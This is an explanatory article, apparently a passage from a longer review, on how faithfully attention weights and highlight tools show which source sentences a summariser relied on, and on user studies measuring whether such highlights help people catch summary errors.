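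Removing the weight also discards information. In the ferry example, rescaling the remaining weights gives "of" a label of 0.75 for source sentence 1, which suggests heavy reliance on the article. The original weight of 0.6 on the full stop indicated that the word depended little on any source sentence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue for this reason that cross-attention explains the model's predictions well even where it aligns words badly. A labelling tool could keep this information by reporting such weight under "no source". Ferrando and Costa-jussà's figures also suggest that the problem is least common for the words readers most want to check. More than half the weight falls on the final tokens for 49.1% of prepositions, compared with 16% of proper names and 6.8% of numbers.

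Current decoder-only models show the same pattern, which researchers now call an attention sink. *SinkTrack* (2026) reports that the first token of the input keeps a very high weight throughout generation, while attention to the other early tokens fades. *ART* (2026) cites a 2024 study that also found sinks at full stops, colons and line breaks. A sink on the first token has little effect on the labels if the document starts later in the prompt, but a sink on a full stop or line break inside the document distorts them. Diffusion language models fill in a text over several passes, and *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how their sinks move between passes, so a fixed list of tokens to ignore would miss some sinks.

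*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer softmax model needs an attention sink to solve one simple task. The model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it meets a trigger and zero everywhere else. Its error can approach zero only if it puts nearly all its attention weight on a fixed token whenever there is no trigger. When the researchers replaced softmax with ReLU, which allows every weight to be zero, the sinks disappeared and the model still solved the task. A summariser does far more than this, but it also writes many words for which it needs nothing from the source.

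### Weights that are one word out

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared attention in older, non-Transformer translation models with the output of a standard word-alignment program. For five of six translation directions, the source word with the most attention matched the program's choice 72.5% to 78.0% of the time. For German to English, the figure was 14.9%. In the example they show, every attention peak was one position off. The translations were good, and they knew of no intuitive explanation for the mismatch.

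*Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a likely mechanism in Transformers. The decoder computes its attention before it has settled on the next word, when its latest input is the previous word. The attention weights are therefore the same whichever word it writes next, and they may fit the previous word better. This doesn't explain why only one of Koehn and Knowles's six directions was affected.

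The repair is to read the weights one step later, when the word in question has become the decoder's input. These are alignment error rates, in per cent, after combining models for both directions of each language pair:

| Languages | Same step, one layer | Next step, one layer | Same step, all layers | Next step, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German and English | 28.1 | 17.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
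| French and English | 16.0 | 6.6 | 21.2 | 55.1 |
| Romanian and English | 30.9 | 23.9 | 32.7 | 65.3 |

Reading the attention weights one step later helps a great deal in a well-chosen layer but hurts when the weights are averaged over all layers. Kobayashi and colleagues' results suggest why. In their translation model, early layers attended to the source word for the word just read and late layers to the source word for the next one, so an average over all layers mixes the two. For example, when the decoder had read "a" and was about to write "student", the early layers attended to "ein" and the late ones to "Schüler".

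Attention weights read one step later may align better, but they are not a more faithful explanation, because the decoder computes them after it has written the word and so they cannot have influenced it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà similarly object that these weights show how well the model matches a word it has just read with its source, and explain less about why it wrote that word. A developer who wants to measure influence should therefore use the weights from the original step and favour the late layers, even if the results agree somewhat less with human judgments.

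If the attention weights lag by one word, this usually has little effect on the highlighting for whole summary sentences. In "A replacement boat will take foot passengers but no cars", only the first of the ten words gets attention that belongs to the sentence before, in this case to the word "weeks". The lag matters more in a tool that lets readers click on a single word, where clicking on "weeks" might highlight the source of "six". Names that occur only once in the source can be used to check for a lag. If the attention peak for a copied name regularly appears one step late, the weights have shifted.

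### Two true sentences, one false claim

One article that Xu and Durrett examine mentions the rider Charlotte Dujardin's Olympic gold medals with the horse Valegro. The next sentence reports her saying that the Games in Brazil will be the horse's last. BART's summary was that Dujardin "says she will retire from the sport after Rio Olympics". The summary word that Xu and Durrett tested had a probability of 0.01 or less given either sentence alone and 0.63 given both, so highlighting both sentences would be correct. The summary is wrong, and a reader can discover this by checking the second sentence. Highlighting only the first sentence would hide the mistake.

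To find words that depend on more than one source sentence, Xu and Durrett took the hard words, those for which no single source sentence gave a probability of 0.5, and tried every pair of sentences. Pairs raised the probability by at least 0.5 over the best single sentence in 16.7% of cases on CNN/DailyMail and 6.0% on XSum. These are percentages of word choices, not summary sentences. The paper doesn't state the denominator, but it is probably the hard words. For three quarters of all word choices, one source sentence gave a probability of at least 0.95 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.69 on XSum, so fewer than a quarter were hard. If the denominator is the hard words, fusion accounts for at most about 4% of word choices on CNN/DailyMail and 1.5% on XSum. Most of the cases the researchers inspected also reflected the choice of a topic at the start of the summary, not the merging of facts.

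Fusion is much more common when counted by sentence. *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization* (Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues, 2019) used word overlap to estimate that 32% of human-written summary sentences on CNN/DailyMail drew on two or more source sentences. For five summarisers, the share ranged from under 1% to 24%. Annotators judged that 38.3% of these systems' fused sentences introduced incorrect facts.

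The annotators also saw the two best-matching source sentences highlighted, and judged whether these covered the content of the summary sentence. Where a summariser had replaced a name or pronoun from one sentence with a description from the other, the highlights covered the content in 77.6% of cases, but only 53.1% of the summary sentences were true to the article. So at least 24% of these summary sentences were not true to the article even though the highlights covered their content. This gap is large, although the highlights came from word matching rather than attention and the annotators often disagreed. Summary sentences that simply joined two similar-sized pieces of text were true to the article much more often, in 82.6% of cases.

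Highlighting two source sentences doesn't show how they are connected. *Understanding Points of Correspondence between Sentences for Abstractive Summarization* (Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues, 2020) calls the phrases that tie two sentences together points of correspondence. In one article, Robert Downey Jr. walks out of an interview with a British journalist, and the next sentence describes the journalist asking about "the actor's" political beliefs. "A British journalist" corresponds to "the journalist", and "Downey" to "the actor". A pointer-generator model mixed up the two people and wrote that Downey "started asking personal questions about the actor's political beliefs".

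To expose a false fusion, a checker must work out who or what each phrase refers to in both source sentences and compare that with the summary. Matching words isn't enough, because in 1,599 valid fusions from human-written summaries, only 38% of the points of correspondence shared a word. Three programs for resolving references found at most 26% of them. Testing pairs of sentences by deletion shows which two sentences the model combined, but not whether it combined them correctly, and a 30-sentence article has 435 pairs to test. The problem is still current. *InFi-Check* (2026), which works on fact-checking language models, creates test errors by giving one subject the actions or attributes from two sentences.

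### The right passage with the meaning changed

A summary can also distort a single source sentence. Suppose an article says "The council did not approve the harbour plan" and its summary says "The council approved the harbour plan." Labelling that article sentence as the source is correct, because the claim came from it. Summing the attention weights over the sentence combines the weight on "not" with the weights on all the other words.

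Deletion doesn't expose the error either. Without the source sentence, the model has no reason to mention the council's decision, so the probability of the false claim drops and the label passes the test. A more useful experiment changes the detail in question. With invented numbers:

| Source sentence | Probability of "approved" |
|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.05 |
| As written, with "did not approve" | 0.60 |
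| Changed to "approved" | 0.65 |

The model depends on the sentence but hardly on its negation. The same test works for a figure or for the roles of two people. A reader can find the error more easily by comparing the claim with the source sentence, as long as the tool displays the whole sentence. If it highlights only the best-matching words, here "approve the harbour plan", the highlight leaves out the negation.

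Recent papers still study these distortions. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) examines language models' summaries of financial texts and lists errors including facts attached to the wrong entity, incorrect numbers, and lost or inverted negations. *InFi-Check* also lists lost uncertainty, as when "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew". Automatic checks are least dependable when the meaning has changed. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) asked language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to find errors in summaries of conversations. Most did fairly well at spotting remarks attributed to the wrong speaker, but all of them struggled with changed meaning. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

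### A label for a sentence with no source

When nothing in the document supports a summary sentence, the explanation and the summary can both be wrong. A correct explanation would highlight no source sentence, but softmax can't produce that result because it depends only on the differences between scores. If five source positions have attention scores of 9, 7, 7, 7 and 7, the first gets a weight of 0.65. It gets the same weight if the scores are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The highlight therefore looks equally strong in both cases, even if the lower scores reflect a much poorer match with the source.

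Attention weight can also spread thinly over unimportant sentences. *Sparsity and Sentence Structure in Encoder-Decoder Attention of Summarization Systems* (2021) found that most source sentences get some of BART's attention, including unimportant ones, and in its examples the spread was wider on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. A tool that always highlights the top sentence will then choose it by a slim margin. So far, measures of how concentrated the weights are have only weakly predicted when the highlight misleads.

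A source sentence can also influence a summary without supporting what it says. One of Xu and Durrett's XSum articles describes how the cyclist Atherton won every race of the downhill season. BART's summary named the competition as the "UCI Mountain Bike World Cup", though the article never mentions the UCI, cycling's governing body. No single source sentence raised the probability of that name above 0.16, but two sentences about her wins together raised it to 0.71. They influenced the model, which supplied the rest from what it had learned in training. The guess was right, since the UCI does run that competition, but the same summary calls the champion Laura Atherton, and her name is Rachel. If a sentence about Atherton's victory were highlighted, it would match the surname and the result, and a reader could easily accept the first name without checking it.

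Running the model without the article would show whether it produces "Laura" out of habit, but not whether it guessed the name from details in the story. Both cases can be caught by checking whether the highlighted text supports each detail of the claim, then searching the rest of the document for any detail it doesn't support. Software is better at this than at catching changed meaning. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, every model tested did fairly well at finding content from outside the conversation.

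## Whether highlights help people who check summaries

A highlighted sentence exposes an error only if someone reads it and compares it with the summary. Researchers have rarely tested whether people do this. Of the 17 papers on explainable summarisation that Dhaini and colleagues reviewed, seven had people judge the summaries, but only two had people judge the explanations. One of those two used two experts and the other used three. Samples are often still small. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), for example, reports an eight-person test of a system that traces a model's answers to source text.

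The paper with two experts tested attention highlights on people whose job was to check summaries.

### Two editors at Thomson Reuters

Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, studied legal editors at the publisher Thomson Reuters who summarise the allegations in new court cases. The company had trained a pointer-generator, a summariser that can copy words from the source, on 800,000 cases and the editors' summaries. In a blind comparison, editors judged 75% of the model's summaries publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of those written by other editors. The editors therefore had to correct the model's drafts, and to do so they still had to go through cases of 10 to 100 pages.

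The researchers tested two kinds of highlight. For attention highlights, they averaged the model's attention to each source word over the whole summary, smoothed the result over five words, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 in every document, and displayed it in shades of blue. For source highlights, they used a formula to pick the source sentences whose two-word sequences best matched the summary, and the tool marked them all in the same shade.

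The attention highlights were averaged across summary sentences, so they could not show which source sentences each summary sentence drew on. In the ferry story, averaging the labels for summary sentences A and B gives source sentence 1 a score of 0.28 and source sentence 4 a score of 0.27. Both would appear in nearly the same blue, although sentence 1 relates mainly to A and sentence 4 to B.

Two experienced editors took part. In the first round, each reviewed 11 cases with attention highlights and 11 without, and they swapped batches, so every case had one review of each kind. Three weeks later they did the same with source highlights and new cases. The software timed them without their knowledge. These are the median times per case, in seconds:

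| Highlights and editor | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, both editors | 82.9 | 148.0 |
| Attention, editor 1 | 73.3 | 131.7 |
| Attention, editor 2 | 83.5 | 170.7 |
| Source, both editors | 117.9 | 119.5 |
| Source, editor 1 | 117.0 | 72.2 |
| Source, editor 2 | 129.5 | 128.0 |

Case by case, the median saving was 37% with attention highlights and 0.03% with source highlights.

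The first result is stronger than one might expect from only two editors. One editor used the highlights first and the other used them second, and both were much faster with them, so neither practice nor an easier batch of cases can explain the time saved alone. But the significance test (p = 0.0018) treats the 22 cases as the sample, so it provides little evidence about how other editors would do.

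The comparison between the two kinds of highlight is much weaker, because the researchers never timed them side by side. Without highlights, editor 1's median time fell from 131.7 seconds in the first round to 72.2 in the second, about the same as that editor's median with attention highlights. Practice or easier cases may have caused this drop, which was about as large as the saving credited to attention.

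The two kinds of highlights also looked different. The attention highlights shaded much of the document in many tones, while the other kind marked a few sentences in a single tone. Presentation alone can affect results. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave people the same evidence links in every condition and changed only the on-screen layout of the source documents. People were more accurate with either of two spatial layouts than with a linear one. Graded shading based on matching words might therefore have helped the legal editors as much as attention did.

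### Trust in the blue shading

In a survey, both editors agreed that they trusted the summaries when they had attention highlights, and were neutral when they had source highlights. The range of blues in the attention highlights gave them the sense that the model had looked at the whole case. One editor said that this "even if it got it wrong made me trust it more".

That belief was probably false for some cases. The model read only the first 4,800 tokens (roughly words) of a case, and the tool scored everything after that as zero. At 300 words a page, that is about 16 pages, which is close to the average length of the test cases, so the model would have missed the end of the longer ones. The researchers note that allegations usually come early, so the loss may have been small, but an editor could not tell that from the shading. The rescaling also ensured that every document had some dark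 blue, even if the model's attention was spread thinly.

One editor saw pale blue highlighting in a case but no injuries, and felt confident that there were none to report: "if injuries were there they'd been caught by light blue". This assumes that the highlights would show what the model had overlooked. If the model overlooked a passage about injuries, the summary would omit them, and the passage might well get too little attention to be shaded.

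Omissions are hard to catch in any case, because a reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, makes this point about the clinicians who edit them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians without the source document caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions.

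The highlights sometimes helped the editors find mistakes. One summary described an insurance case as a car accident, and the editor noticed and corrected this using the highlighted text. The editors also found details in the paler passages to add to summaries. They were more suspicious with source highlights. A single wrong highlight made one editor lose confidence, and they spent extra time checking that the tool had marked the right section.

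That suspicion slowed editing, but it may also have helped the editors catch errors. Nobody counted the errors that remained after editing, so the 37% time saving could mean that the editors found the relevant passages sooner or that they checked less. Norkute and colleagues left measuring the number of edits and the quality of the edited summaries to future work, and suggested having independent reviewers grade the summaries without knowing which highlights the editor had seen.

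They also concluded that attention highlights were useful partly because they more closely represented the model's decision-making. The times can't establish this. A tool that marked the allegations in every case without using the summariser might save just as much time, because allegations are what the editors need to read. Faithful highlights could even slow editors down, because if the model had drawn on the wrong passage, the highlights would direct them there first.

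In a separate paper, *AI Explainability*, Norkute (2021) contrasts the pilot with a 2019 experiment by Branting and colleagues, in which people decided legal cases with or without attention highlights. The highlights did not demonstrably improve speed or accuracy, and participants struggled to see how the highlighted text related to the issue they were deciding. Norkute infers that the same kind of explanation can be useful for one task and useless for another.

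### Studies that counted errors

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) found a large benefit from highlights that were not derived from the model's internals. They prompted GPT-4 to summarise a medical note, split the summary into claims and match each claim to a passage of the note. When a reader hovers over a claim, the matching passage is highlighted. The researchers acknowledge that these links may not reflect how the model wrote the summary.

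Twenty people answered questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors. They answered 70% of the questions correctly with the links (about 28 of 40) and 12.5% without them (about 5 of 40). They were also faster with the links, taking 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. On summaries that physicians had verified, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant (90% correct with the links and 75% without). The links helped people work faster and avoid being misled, at least in this setting. But the notes were short, about 300 words, and each question directed the reader to a topic on which the summary and note disagreed, a hint that an editor reviewing a draft doesn't get.

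Accuracy differed significantly between the two conditions but confidence did not, so measuring only confidence would have missed the effect. Physicians checked 159 links, of which 129 were completely correct. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a false claim look better supported than it is.

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) observed over-trust of this kind. They prompted language models to mark key facts in a question and the matching facts in the answer, so the highlights came from the generated text and not from attention weights. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to judge each answer to arithmetic and reading questions, and half the answers were wrong. With highlights, the students' average time fell from 62 to 47 seconds and their accuracy on correct answers rose from 79% to 84%, but their accuracy on wrong answers fell from 72% to 55%.

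At these rates, highlights improve overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are right. With a model that is right 90% of the time, highlights would improve overall accuracy, but users would miss 45% of the model's errors instead of 28%.

The two studies may have reached different results because their highlights led people to read different things. A link in *Traceable Text* could take the reader to a passage that contradicted the claim. The matching colours in *HoT* showed that an answer had used facts from the question, but many answers with faulty reasoning also use those facts.

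Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) directly compared different kinds of help in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They gave 162 people details that a model had supposedly extracted from news articles about wildlife conservation, and deliberately made about 30% of them wrong. One group could consult the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search formula ranked closest to the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. None of this help came from the internals of the model that produced the answers.

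| Help | Seconds per correct judgement | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 81% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 41% |

The last two columns are estimates from each group's published accuracy and acceptance rates. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (86%, 83% and 81%), but this measure doesn't show how many errors the third group missed. That group was also the fastest, so anyone who measured only time, as in the legal pilot, would have recommended the explanations. On longer answers, such as lists and summaries of findings, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations.

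*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 406 participants, but it did not involve summaries. Participants judged whether news items were true with the help of an automatic rating. One group saw only the rating. A second also saw a readability score and highlights on emotional language and claims worth checking, and a third saw explanations based on human fact-checkers' work. Both kinds of help made the system seem more useful and easier to understand, but neither consistently improved people's judgements, and Schmitt and colleagues warn of over-reliance.

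Since the pilot, researchers have built new tools for legal summaries but have not yet run a better test of whether highlights help. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for checking summaries of sworn testimony but reports no trial with users. One language model lists the facts in a transcript with page and line numbers, and another compares the list with the summary. The highlights therefore come from reading the two texts, not from the summariser's internals. In one example, the summary gives the value of a "life insurance policy" as $10 million, and the tool flags the citation because the testimony supports the amount but not the type of policy.

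The prototype also lists facts that the summary leaves out. For the editor who was looking for injuries, this list would be a better safeguard than pale shading, because its accuracy doesn't depend on what the summariser attended to. Farzi and colleagues cite the Thomson Reuters pilot as evidence that highlighting significantly improved legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time. This overstates the evidence, because the pilot had only two editors and their survey answers were too few for any meaningful statistical analysis.

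### A test with planted errors

A better experiment would give editors a mixture of correct summaries and summaries with one planted error, such as a changed figure, a lost negation or a missing allegation. Each summary would come with one of four displays, chosen at random:

| Display | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| No highlights | How many errors editors catch unaided |
| Highlights from the model's internals | Whether these help |
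| Highlights from matching the texts, in the same shades | Whether the internals add anything |
| The same amount of shading on the wrong sentences | Whether editors read what is highlighted |

If misplaced highlights saved editors as much time as real ones, the highlights would be saving time by reassuring editors. If editors caught fewer errors with misplaced highlights than with none, the difference would measure how much highlights can mislead them.

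The researchers would record the time, the share of errors caught and the share of correct summaries wrongly flagged. They need both shares because an editor who flags everything catches every error. A standard measure combines them:

d′ = z(errors caught) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from 50%. For Nguyen and colleagues' students, d′ was roughly 1.4 without highlights and 1.1 with them, so highlights made them slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and more willing to accept both. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the estimates of d′ were similar, at about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the paragraphs and 1.8 for the explanations, so most of the harm came from a greater willingness to accept, which training or warnings might reduce.

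Such a test would need far more than two editors. Detecting a drop in the share of errors caught from 72% to 55%, with the usual 80% power, takes about 120 independent judgements of faulty summaries for each display, and more if each editor makes several judgements.

Planted errors also tend to be easier to find than real ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the same automatic judge scored 0.94 on errors the researchers constructed and 0.83 on errors physicians curated.

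Planted errors pose a further problem for attention highlights, because the model didn't write them. Researchers could feed the altered summary back through the model and record its attention, but those weights would not explain how a mistake arose. Some of the summaries should therefore contain the model's own mistakes, as in *Traceable Text*, and researchers should use deletion tests to identify the source sentences behind those mistakes. Faithful highlights should most clearly outperform text matching where the model misread a sentence.
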